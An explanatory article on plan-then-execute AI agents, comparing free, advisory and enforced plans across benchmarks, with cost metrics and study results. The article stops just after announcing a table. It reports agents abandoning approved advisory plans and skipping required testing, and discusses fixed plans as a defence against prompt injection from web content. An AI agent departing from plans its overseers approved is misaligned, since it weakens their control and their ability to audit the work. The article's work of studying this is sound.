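# The performance cost of making AI executors follow approved plans

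## Plans, executors and how the cost is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line, that works through a task in many steps. The people who run an agent can let the model choose each step, or they can require it to follow steps written and approved beforehand. An approved plan gives people more control over how the work gets done. It also sometimes lowers and sometimes raises the agent's success rate, and the size of that change is the plan's performance cost.

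A planner, which may be a person or a model, writes the steps. An approver accepts or rejects them before any work begins, and an executor then carries them out by calling tools. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this design for software engineers and calls it "plan-then-execute". Its approver, called the verifier, may be a human expert, a second language model or a rule-based checker. Its executor can be anything from a short program that turns each step into a fixed function call to a full agent that works out how to finish each step.

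### One bug, fixed freely and then to a plan

Suppose an executor is given a bug report for an open-source Python library. Without an approved plan, it might search the code for the function named in the report, open the file, find a suspicious line, change it and submit the change. Nobody sets the order of these steps in advance. If the first search found nothing, the executor would try another, and if the cause looked obvious, it might skip testing.

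The usual free executor runs the loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). At step t, the model chooses its next action based on its context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything it has observed (o) and done (a) so far. ReAct also lets the model write thoughts, which change nothing in the outside world but join the context and so influence what the model does next. Thoughts often contain plans, so a free executor may well have a plan, but it can drop it at any moment without breaking a rule.

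Even this loop imposes some structure, which worsens performance. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, Yao and colleagues got 27.4% right with ReAct and 29.4% with step-by-step reasoning and no tools. When they labelled a sample of failures by hand, reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of those from reasoning without tools. They attributed part of the difference to the rigid alternation of thought, action and observation. The free executor in these comparisons therefore still has some constraints, though fewer than the executor it is compared with.

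Suppose the library's maintainer wants to see the approach first. The planner proposes four steps: find the code responsible, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and run tests to validate the patch. The maintainer approves. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied this plan in *From Plan to Action*, and several coding agents have it in their standing instructions. In one run, the model DeepSeek-R1 opened the faulty file, wrote and ran a test that reproduced the bug, edited the file, wrote a fuller test, edited again to handle corner cases, re-ran the test and submitted a working fix. In another run under the same instructions, the agent read files for three steps, patched the code on the fourth and submitted without testing anything. The patch did not resolve the bug.

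The second run was possible because the plan was advisory. The plan was in the model's instructions, and nothing in the surrounding program stopped the agent from skipping half of it. Under an enforced plan, the program issues the steps in order, so the patching step does not start until the reproduction step has finished. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares free, advisory and enforced conditions. Enforcement controls which steps happen and in what order, but it does not ensure that any step goes well. An executor that is itself a ReAct agent still has plenty of freedom within each step.

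Neither study had a person approve a plan for each task. Liu and colleagues used one plan for every bug, and Oota and colleagues had the model write its own. Both studies measure what happens when an executor has to follow a plan, which is the part of the question an experiment can isolate. They provide less evidence about the kind of plan a person would approve.

The two bug-fixing runs also show the difference between supervising outcomes and supervising process. An overseer who supervises outcomes checks whether the tests pass at the end, while one who supervises process checks the steps. If the four-step run that skipped testing had happened to produce a correct patch, it would have earned full marks for outcome and poor marks for process. An overseer who sees only the outcome also cannot tell whether the agent reasoned its way to a fix or remembered it from its training data.

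Overseers want approved plans so that they can inspect the plan before work starts and check the work against it afterwards. Del Rosario and colleagues call the plan an auditable artifact and add that an agent is harder to hijack if it settles its plan before reading any web page or email. A malicious instruction in a page can then corrupt the data passing between steps but cannot add a step.

### Adherence cost and retention

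Let F be the free executor's success rate on a set of tasks and P its success rate under the plan. Then

adherence cost = F − P

retention = P / F

A negative adherence cost means the plan helped. Retention expresses the same comparison as a ratio, so a retention of 0.9 means the planned executor solved nine tasks for every ten the free one solved.

Consider an invented set of 100 tasks. The free executor solves 50 and the planned one 42, which gives an adherence cost of 8 percentage points and a retention of 0.84. Underneath, the results look like this:

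| | Solved under the plan | Failed under the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the free executor | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Failed by the free executor | 7 | 43 | 50 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The plan changed the result on 22 tasks, losing 15 and gaining 7, for a net loss of 8. With the plan, the executor still solved 35 of the 50 tasks it had solved without it, or 70%. Retention is higher, at 0.84, because it also counts the seven newly solved tasks, so it should not be read as the share of the original 50 that the executor kept. Imposing the plan only on the tasks that needed it would have solved 57, more than the executor solved either with or without the plan, but would require identifying those tasks beforehand. An 8-point loss may therefore call for a better rule about when to impose the plan, and not necessarily for giving the plan up.

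The 8-point gap in the table would be weak evidence that one side is better if it came from a single run of 100 tasks. Only the 22 tasks with different results help show which side is better, and a fair coin tossed 22 times splits at least as unevenly as 15 to 7 about 13% of the time.

Adherence cost and retention can also rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a plan lowers a weak model's success rate from 20% to 16% and a strong model's from 80% to 72%. The strong model has twice the adherence cost (8 points against 4) but higher retention (0.90 against 0.80). Whether the cost "grows with capability" therefore depends partly on which measure one uses. A careful study reports success rates both with and without the plan, so that readers can compute either measure.

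### What a fair comparison needs

Measuring the effect of a plan requires using the same model with and without it. One selling point of plan-then-execute designs is that a strong, expensive model can plan while a cheap one executes, but comparing that pair with a free agent measures differences between the models as much as the effect of the plan. Oota and colleagues kept the model, its tools and its sampling settings fixed within each comparison, and capped every condition at 24 steps in the environment. A reproduction test required by the plan uses up some of those steps, so under a tight cap, part of the measured performance loss comes from the cap.

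The number of attempts also has to match. One of the enforced designs in the same study, called Search, writes up to four candidate plans, executes each from a fresh start and has a judge model pick the best result. With Qwen3.6-35B on software bugs, Search solved 29.6% of tasks and a single free run solved 17.9%, so planning appeared to add nearly 12 points. Oota and colleagues then gave the free executor three runs and the same judge, and it solved 30.4%. The extra attempts explained the whole gain on software bugs, but Search kept a large lead on the household tasks after the same correction.

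The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual way to estimate it. Run the executor n times on a task, with n no smaller than k, and count the c successes. For that task,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k runs drawn at random from the n are all failures. An executor that succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 has a pass@3 of 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. The average over all tasks is the reported score.

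Pass@k makes an agent look better than it is unless someone can identify the successful attempt, which in coding requires having the hidden tests. An overseer who needs dependable work may care more about pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. The same executor has a pass^3 of 1/120, under 1%.

Repeated runs matter even when k is 1. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the same 500 coding tasks. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, did not help. In one case, two runs of the same model on the same issue matched for 93 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) before one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first looked in one assumed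 file and broke the code with a misplaced patch, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the issue.

With the typical spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found, a researcher needs about 36 runs per agent to reliably detect a 1-point difference, nine for a 2-point difference and two for a 5-point difference. These figures assume 500 tasks. Based on standard sampling arithmetic, the spread would be roughly twice as wide with 100 tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the spread is not a universal constant and recommends estimating it locally before treating a gain of 2 or 3 points as an improvement.

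Noise inflates the counts of lost and gained tasks even more than the net figure. Liu and colleagues found 96 cases, across four models, in which an agent fixed a bug without the four-step plan but failed with it, although the plan raised every model's total. They then ran the plan three times and kept only the bugs on which its result never varied, which left 31 of the 96 cases. In these, they found agents that had written a faulty reproduction test, as the plan required, and then kept changing their patches to try to satisfy it. So plans do cause some failures for identifiable reasons, but about two thirds of the apparent losses were on bugs where the plan's result varied between runs.

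Finally, a study has to show that the executor followed the plan. Models often drift from advisory plans, so an adherence cost of zero might mean either that the plan did no harm or that it had no effect. Liu and colleagues assigned each action to a phase, then scored every run on how many planned phases it covered, whether they first appeared in the right order, and whether the run included phases outside the plan. Oota and colleagues matched each declared step to the actions taken and counted the plan as followed only if every checkable step appeared in order, with extra actions allowed in between.

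Labelling single actions by phase proved much easier to do consistently than judging whether a whole run had kept to a detailed plan. Two people labelling actions agreed almost perfectly with each other and with Liu and colleagues' program (a kappa of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). In Oota and colleagues' check, two people judging whole runs reached only 0.35, and the program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Fine-grained adherence scores for advisory plans are therefore somewhat suspect. This is mostly not a problem for enforced plans, because the log of the program enforcing the plan records which steps it handed out.

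### The test suites

Most of the measurements come from a handful of public benchmarks:

- SWE-bench: real, already resolved GitHub issues from Python projects, where hidden tests decide whether the agent's patch works.
- ALFWorld: household chores in a text-based simulation, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine.
- WebArena: navigation, information retrieval and other multi-step tasks in a realistic web environment.
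- Mind2Web: multi-step tasks on many different websites, with scores for single steps as well as whole tasks.
- OSWorld: open-ended tasks on a real computer desktop.

Scores on SWE-bench call for caution. Most studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers screened for fairness. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on this subset. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model it tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30%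 of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

A test that rejects correct patches is a tolerable fault when measuring adherence cost, since it tends to fail runs with and without the plan alike and shrink the difference between them. Memorised fixes distort the measurement more. A model that has memorised the patch has little to gain from writing a reproduction test first, and a plan that requires one can slow it down or lead it away from the correct fix. Liu and colleagues suspected that memorisation explained why their agents fixed some bugs only without the plan.

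## Plans enforced by the program: where structure helps and where it costs

Oota and colleagues ran three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on 134 tasks from ALFWorld, 1,341 from Mind2Web, 500 from SWE-bench Verified and 204 from WebArena, using three random seeds. They compared the free, advisory and enforced conditions. In the advisory condition, the model chose a type of plan before writing the plan.

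In the enforced condition, each of the four types of plan has its own program:

- Fixed ("predefined" in the study): the model writes between two and eight steps before acting, and the program hands them out in order. Nothing that happens along the way changes the remaining steps.
- Sequential: the program hands out one step, and the model can revise the rest after seeing the result.
- Hierarchical: the model splits the task into two to four subgoals and splits these again, up to three levels deep, until each piece is a single action for a worker to carry out.
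- Search: the program tries up to four competing plans, and the judge model that picks among the results cannot see the benchmark's hidden scoring.

One hierarchical plan for putting a pepper shaker in a drawer has two subgoals, getting the shaker and putting it away. Getting it means going to the countertop and taking the shaker. Putting it away means going to the drawer, opening it and placing the shaker inside.

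To compare the types fairly, Oota and colleagues sent every task through all four programs, whichever type the model would have chosen for itself.

### What happens when nothing enforces the plan

Models often abandoned the advisory plans. Oota and colleagues report that about 22 to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench kept the plan's structure, but their table of per-model results includes lower figures. The table gives ranges of 21.5 to 27.4% on ALFWorld, 28.2 to 44.6% on Mind2Web and 12.1 to 25.4% on SWE-bench, where Gemma had the lowest figure. WebArena runs kept the structure more often, at 42.2 to 67.9% in the same table, although the study's text gives a narrower and higher range.

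The models were less likely to follow longer plans in full. On ALFWorld, they followed 37 to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some of this decline comes from the scoring, because missing any one step fails the whole plan and longer plans have more steps to miss. Qwen followed 36.5% of its four- and five-step plans on ALFWorld. If it had the same independent chance of following each step, that chance would be about 80%, and it would follow roughly 23% of six- and seven-step plans in full. It followed only 9.5%. On Mind2Web, the same calculation gives 19%, close to the 17.9% Qwen achieved. The extra steps alone can therefore explain Qwen's decline on Mind2Web, but not all of its decline on ALFWorld.

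The structure checker is imprecise, as the low agreement between its human judges showed. The human check covered 100 ALFWorld runs and none from the other suites. The exact percentages could therefore be quite different, but noise in the checker is unlikely to explain the whole drop from nearly half to almost nothing.

### Success with and without enforcement

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the repeated runs.

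| Suite | Model | Free | Advisory plan | Fixed plan, enforced | Hierarchical plan, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 84.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 71.4 |
| | Gemma-4 | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 60.0 |
| Mind2Web | DeepSeek-V4 | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| | Gemma-4 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 8.3 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
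| | Qwen3.6 | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 33.0 |
| | Gemma-4 | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 29.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 53.7 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 39.5 |
| | Gemma-4 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 37.8 |

Advisory plans raised success in six rows and lowered it in six, never by more than 4.4 points. The models mostly did not follow these plans, so we can learn little from the differences about how much following a plan lowers performance.

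Enforced plans had larger effects, in both directions. With a fixed plan, DeepSeek's success on ALFWorld rose from 44.0% to 55.6%, an adherence cost of −11.6 points. On WebArena it fell from 45.5% to 37.2%, a cost of 8.3 points and a retention of 0.82. In the table, fixed plans helped in seven rows and hurt in five. Most of the losses are small enough to be noise. For example, DeepSeek's loss of 1.2 points on SWE-bench is well within the 3-point standard deviation between runs of the fixed plan. DeepSeek lost only 1 point on Mind2Web, but it solved so few of those tasks without a fixed plan that retention was 0.83, about the same as on WebArena.

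Hierarchical plans beat the free executor in ten rows. They lost only on Mind2Web, by less than 2 points each time. The largest gain was Gemma's rise from 11.2% to 60.0% on ALFWorld. The fixed plan alone raised Gemma to 51.5%, so the gain probably reflects how badly it handles one long loop as much as the quality of its plans.

In this study, the SWE-bench environment blocked agents from running tests, so the gains there cannot come from making an agent test its patch, which Liu and colleagues' four-step plan required. The plans in this study consisted mostly of instructions to locate the faulty code, read the code around it, make a small fix and check for other places that needed the same change.

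### Separating structure from extra attempts

Search had the highest score of any plan type in six of the twelve model-suite combinations, including 91.8% for DeepSeek on ALFWorld. But it averaged 3.35 attempts per task, so the fair comparison is again with three free runs and the same judge. The table below also shows, in percent, how often at least one of the three free runs succeeded (pass@3) and the result of a single hierarchical run.

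| Suite | Model | Three free runs, judge picks | Three free runs, any success | Search | One hierarchical run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | DeepSeek-V4 | 52.6 | 60.0 | 91.8 | 84.0 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 79.6 | 71.4 |
| SWE-bench | DeepSeek-V4 | 41.0 | 51.3 | 40.0 | 44.2 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 30.4 | 38.1 | 29.6 | 33.0 |
| WebArena | DeepSeek-V4 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 58.0 | 53.7 |
| | Qwen3.6 | 38.6 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 39.5 |

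On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's search runs, like Qwen's, did no better than three free runs with a judge choosing among them. On ALFWorld, they solved far more tasks than three free runs would have even if the best run were always chosen. The WebArena results are harder to interpret. At least one of DeepSeek's three free runs succeeded on 59.4% of tasks, slightly more than search solved, but the judge chose among them so poorly that the result was no better than a single run. Search may have beaten the judged free runs there partly because it gave the judge an easier choice. It also had four attempts per task, while the free runs had three.

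The hierarchical plan had only one attempt, and it beat three judged free runs in all six rows, though by less than a point for Qwen on WebArena. Extra attempts therefore cannot explain its gains. Extra computation might explain some of them, because hierarchical runs called the model more often and generated more tokens than free runs, and no condition gave a single free run the same amount of computation. But more computation did not reliably bring more success. On ALFWorld, search solved more tasks than hierarchical planning for DeepSeek and Qwen while using fewer tokens.

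The results with retries also weaken the case for giving each task its own type of plan. Picking the best of the four types for every SWE-bench task, with hindsight, would have let DeepSeek solve 55.2%, compared with 44.2% using hierarchical plans throughout. But three tries with hierarchical plans reached 53.8%. The models also showed no skill at matching plan types to tasks. When Oota and colleagues randomly shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, its expected success did not change by more than chance could explain. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek solved 72.1% of tasks with the types it chose and 91.8% when it used search every time.

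### Enforced plans that nobody finished

Many plans did not fit within the cap of 24 steps. The models finished the whole fixed plan on 54 to 73% of ALFWorld tasks, 3 to 9% of Mind2Web tasks and 1% of SWE-bench tasks. The SWE-bench figure covers only DeepSeek and Qwen, with one seed. The cap may therefore account for some of the measured performance loss from fixed plans.

Hierarchical plans were longer and went unfinished even more often. DeepSeek's plans for SWE-bench averaged 13.7 actions, of which it completed an average of 2.0. It finished the whole plan on 0.5% of tasks but fixed 44.2% of the bugs, its highest rate in any condition, so nearly all of its successes must have come with most of the plan undone.

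The workers' instructions in the fixed, hierarchical and search programs suggest how. They describe the assigned piece as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and tell the worker to ignore it if the task needs something else, so a worker asked to find a function could also fix it.

This is a weaker guarantee than "enforced" implies for someone who wants each approved step carried out. The gains in the table come from organising the work around a plan while letting the worker depart from it. A stricter program could perform worse, since its workers could not make up for a bad step, but it could also prevent some errors. *TAPE* (2026) distinguishes planning errors, in which the model's reasoning leads to a bad action, from sampling errors, in which the reasoning is right but random token sampling produces a different action. A program that permits only the planned action removes sampling errors, but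 a worker allowed to ignore its instructions can still make them.

### Why structure helps on long tasks

The gains appear to have come mainly from longer tasks. On short ALFWorld tasks, all the conditions performed similarly. As tasks got longer, success fell sharply in free and advisory runs but much less with hierarchical plans and search. Oota and colleagues found a similar pattern on WebArena.

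Long tasks are hard partly because small errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes will finish 82% of ten-step tasks but only 45% of forty-step ones. A plan helps with this only if it makes individual steps more reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a task where they were given the necessary plan and knowledge and only had to execute the plan. Accuracy still fell as the task got longer. Earlier mistakes in a model's own output made further mistakes more likely, an effect separate from the difficulty of reading a long context.

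Agents also lose track of instructions over long runs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. One shopping agent set a filter for new products, navigated for a long time and then put a renewed item in the cart. The requirement was still in its context, but the agent no longer acted on it. A program can prevent this kind of lapse by restating the current subgoal at each step, and it can clear away old mistakes by starting each worker afresh. Wang and colleagues recommend hierarchical subplanning and memory that retrieves earlier constraints, but they tested neither. They also found that planning errors caused many of the failures, often early in a run, where they were hard to undo. A program that enforces a bad plan would preserve those errors.

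In *ReAcTree*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) more directly tested the effect of splitting up the work. The hierarchical program in the study by Oota and colleagues is partly modeled on this system. ReAcTree gives each subgoal to an agent whose context holds only what that agent has seen and done, instead of giving one agent the whole history. On 100 simulated household tasks, without any added memory, Qwen2.5-72B solved 31% with ReAcTree and 13% with ReAct.

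In a further comparison, both systems had memory aids. One task was to put wine and juice on the coffee table. The ReAct agent never left the kitchen, so it missed the wine, which was in a bedroom. The split-up system made the wine a separate goal and searched several rooms for it.

The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the split, solving 2% with it and 7% without it. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated example in its prompt. When they gave both systems relevant past examples and a record of where objects were, the small model also did better with the split, solving 37% compared with 13% without it. *HiPER* (2026) reports that telling an untrained base model to plan and then execute cut its success on ALFWorld from 8.3% to 2.9%, but that models trained with the same instructions generally outperformed those trained with ReAct. Apparently, a model has to be able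 to handle the structure before it can benefit from it.

How subgoals are combined also matters. The full version of ReAcTree can use subgoals as fallbacks, so if the wine is not in one room, the next subgoal is to look in another. When Choi and colleagues allowed only plain sequences, in which one failed subgoal ends the attempt, the 72B model dropped from 61% to 46% and the 7B model from 37% to 15%. A fixed list of steps has no such fallbacks. These results support dividing up the work, but they do not show that a division approved in advance would do as well, because ReAcTree's agents create their subgoals while working.

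### Plans that look good

If enforcement helps by organising the work, better plans should help more. Oota and colleagues had a judge model score each ALFWorld plan from 0 to 3, based only on the goal, the available tools and the plan. The judge checked for missing subtasks, unsuitable tools, illogical order and wasted steps.

Plan quality scores barely predicted success on individual tasks. The correlation was never above 0.18, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation, and it was often slightly negative. DeepSeek's sequential plans averaged 2.84 and led to success on 64% of tasks. Its search plans averaged 2.53 but led to success on 91%. Its advisory plans also averaged 2.84, but the free loop that received them solved 48%.

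Part of the explanation may be that the judge saw few bad plans. Nearly all the average scores were high, between 2.4 and 2.9, and a score that varies so little cannot predict much. A reviewer might still help by rejecting hopeless plans, but among plans that look reasonable, this judge's score barely predicts which tasks the agent will complete.

### Where structure costs

Tasks with entirely predictable steps leave little room for a plan to help or hurt. In *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, Dhage (2026) had two small models calculate expected losses on twelve loans and classify ten contract clauses. A program forced them through four stages and permitted one tool at each. The models succeeded 97 to 100% of the time with or without the program. Checking the plan before the first tool call made one model 14 to 25% faster than it was without the program and the other 41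 to 47% slower, apparently because the second more often had to rewrite a plan that failed the check.

Tasks that call for several tools in a foreseeable order show larger gains, even from advisory plans. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of multi-turn function calling. Success rose from 61% with ReAct to 94% when the executor had a plan. But the share of runs with no invalid call, such as an update to a record the agent had not yet looked up, fell from 69% to 47%, and the agent repaired its mistakes as it went. When a second model checked the plan before execution and sent it back for revision if necessary, success stayed at 94% and the share of runs with no invalid call also rose to 94%.

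That advantage did not appear on τ³-bench, in which agents handle airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. With the same initial plans, checking changed the share of clean runs by less than a percentage point and added almost three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that customers' replies and changes in the system may make plans out of date, but they did not test this.

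Household robots provide another counterexample, this time on long tasks. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty* (2026) found that ReAct completed 45% of tasks, against 32% and 33% for two systems with explicit planners. Those two systems also differ from ReAct in other ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of following a plan. Still, the result shows that long tasks do not always benefit from explicit planning.

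DeepSeek's results on WebArena allow a cleaner comparison, because the model and the tasks stay the same. The fixed plan lowered its score by 8.3 points, and revising the plan after each step recovered less than 2 of them, but the hierarchical plan raised its score by 8.2. One difference is that in the hierarchical program, the model splits a subgoal into concrete actions only when it reaches that subgoal, after seeing the results of the earlier ones. A person approving such a plan at the start would see a few broad phases, and the model would write most of the steps later.

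## Plans fixed before anything is observed

Under the fixed plans of the previous section, a worker could still look at the current page or room and depart from a step that no longer made sense. In some systems, a planner instead writes the whole plan (a₁, …, a_T) from the user's query q alone, a program carries it out, and nothing that happens during execution can add a step. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) calls this the full-horizon approach.

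A plan fixed before anything is observed is the strictest kind of approved plan, because the approver can see every step that might occur. It can also reduce the executor's performance the most, because the planner has to settle questions in advance that the executor could answer by looking at the screen.

### The value of looking first

Let s be the state of the world when the executor acts, such as which page is open, and let u(a, s) be the chance that action a succeeds in that state. A planner who cannot see s can do no better than pick the action with the highest average chance of success. An executor that sees s first can pick the best action for that state. Then

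maxₐ E[u(a, s)] ≤ E[maxₐ u(a, s)]

where E is the average over states, weighted by how likely each one is. The proof takes two steps. Whatever action the planner picks, in each state it does no better than the best action for that state. Averaging over the states preserves this, and it holds for every action the planner could pick, including the best one.

The value of an observation is how much better an executor can do on average by seeing it before choosing an action. Suppose a website's search box is at the top of the page 70% of the time and behind a menu otherwise. Looking first raises the success rate by 30 percentage points, because an executor that looks always succeeds, while a planner that must name one place in advance succeeds 70% of the time.

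The gap is zero when one action is best in every state. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, extend this idea to whole tasks. They call a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data are. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data independent because a program can pass the text along unread, but creating a calendar event only if one of those emails contains a meeting request is not, because the right calls depend on the emails' contents.

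The inequality compares the best possible choices. A real executor can look at the screen and still choose badly, so a good plan written without seeing it may perform better.

### Three unknown conditions

A planner can recover much of the loss by writing a plan that branches. Suppose it has to write the steps for looking up a monthly weather forecast on a computer it cannot see. The browser may be open or closed, a cookie banner may or may not cover the page, and the forecast may be on its own tab or inside a menu. These three conditions are independent, and the two outcomes of each are equally likely and call for different actions.

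A straight-line plan has to guess all three conditions, so it succeeds with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or one time in eight. A branching plan checks each condition as it comes up and takes the matching action. If each check is right 95% of the time, and any wrong check ruins the task, the plan succeeds with probability 0.95³, or about 86%. A free executor that reads the screen with the same reliability would do no better, so the branching plan has no adherence cost in this example.

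The trouble comes as conditions accumulate.

| Unknown conditions | Straight-line plan succeeds | Branching plan succeeds | Possible paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 86% | 8 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 60% | 1,024 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 36% | 1,048,576 |

The planner can sometimes avoid writing out every path. If the steps for dismissing a cookie banner are the same however the browser was opened, the branches can rejoin, and three checks in a row cover all eight paths. If each answer changes everything that follows, the plan needs one first check, two second checks and four third checks, seven in all. With ten conditions, the plan needs ten checks if the branches rejoin after each one and 1,023 if they never do.

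A branching plan also covers only the conditions the planner anticipated. If it has no branch for cookie banners but checks for the other two conditions, its chance of success drops from 86% to 45%.

Repeated attempts can partly substitute for observation. Five straight-line plans, each guessing the three conditions independently, would succeed at least once on about 49% of tasks, because five guesses cover more of the possibilities than one. Systems that plan without observing anything therefore score much higher at pass@5 than at pass@1.

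### Programs for a screen the planner cannot see

A computer-use agent operates a desktop by reading the screen, clicking and typing, and normally looks at a new screenshot before every action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that commits to a full plan first, so that malicious web content cannot add new steps. GPT-5 reads the request, often a single sentence, and writes a program with branches and loops. It never sees the screen. While the program runs, a second model looks at the screenshots and reports what is there or where to click. The program uses these answers to choose among the branches GPT-5 has already written.

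Foerster and colleagues first gave the planner only general instructions. Within three attempts, it solved 11 of 60 OSWorld tasks (18.3%), mostly short ones such as changing a font size. They then told it to get a description of the screen before each action and check it against an expected condition. They also supplied routines for common problems, such as cookie banners and failed clicks. With these changes, the system solved 35 of the 60 tasks (58.3%) within three attempts, and first-attempt successes rose from 4 to 25. The two versions differ in several ways, so the gain cannot be attributed to the checks alone.

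The plans also became much longer. The table compares them with plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking, travel and Slack tasks that agents carry out by calling named functions.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Desktop, general instructions | Desktop, checks and fallbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

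Roughly half of the steps in the longest plans are fallbacks that do not run in any given execution. Forty yes-or-no branches could produce about a trillion paths, and the planner fits them into 213 lines only because most of the branches rejoin. Foerster and colleagues point out that a person could inspect such a plan before it runs, but that person would have to read 213 lines of code to approve a one-sentence request.

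Even a long plan can be based on a misunderstanding of the request. One OSWorld task asks the agent to "Browse the natural products database" and starts with drugs.com already open. The right page is a few links away, under a list of drug categories. The planner could not see which site was open, and it tended to search the web for a different natural products database it had learned about in training. Foerster and colleagues had to add strong general advice to explore the open site first.

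### What "57% retained" measures

Foerster and colleagues report that their system retains up to 57% of frontier models' performance and improves smaller models by up to 19%. Both figures come from comparisons in which the planned system had more attempts than the one without a fixed plan.

| Model reading the screen | Tasks | Free, one attempt | Planned, one attempt | Planned, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
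| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The 109 it had solved alone | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%), five attempts |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | All 339 with automatic scoring | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%), three attempts |

The 57% is the share of Claude's 109 solved tasks that the planned system solved at least once in five attempts. On its first attempt it solved 28.4%, which is closer to what a user gets from a single run.

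However, 28.4% probably understates retention, which also counts tasks that only the planned system solves. Nobody ran the planned system on the 230 tasks that Claude had failed alone. Some of the 109 tasks that Claude had solved alone were probably also lucky successes, which a second free run would not have repeated. For UI-TARS, counting newly solved tasks made a large difference. On its first attempt, the planned system solved 25 of the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved alone, or 42%. Over all 339 tasks it solved 51, about half of which UI-TARS had failed alone, so retention was 85%. Claude would probably have gained fewer new tasks, because GPT-5's planning had less to add to a stronger model.

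The 19% gain for small models disappears when the number of attempts is equal. It comes from comparing 24.4% for UI-TARS without a plan after one attempt with 29.0% for the planned system after three. Both percentages include 30 tasks that no script can check and that count as successes by default. On first attempts alone, the plan lowered the number of solved tasks from 60 to 51. That drop is small enough to be noise, but the comparison shows no gain, even though GPT-5 wrote the plans for a model with only 7 billion parameters.

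The step limit also affects the comparison. Foerster and colleagues stopped the free agents after 15 steps, and Claude scored 37.7% overall. Its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%, and the planned system would have retained a smaller share of that score.

Extra attempts helped some planners much more than others. On 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved three at the first attempt and 12 within five attempts. Gemini 3 Pro solved five at the first attempt but only six within five attempts, because its plans for a given task hardly varied and so repeated the same guesses. Seventeen tasks are too few to rank the planners, but the pattern is consistent with new attempts helping by covering new possibilities.

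### The same model with and without the plan

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. They tested a later system of the same kind on 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld in which agents can call some named functions as well as click. For two models, the free agent and the planned system used the same model throughout, and every configuration had up to five attempts of at most 20 steps each.

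Claude Sonnet 5 solved 51.0% of the tasks when acting freely and 38.8% when following the plan, a drop of 12.2 points, so it retained 76% of its original success rate. Kimi K2.5 fell 16.6 points, from 42.1% to 25.5%, and retained 61%. UI-TARS improved from 23.5% to 36.8%, but it followed plans written by GPT-5.

The table shows the number of tasks solved in each application.

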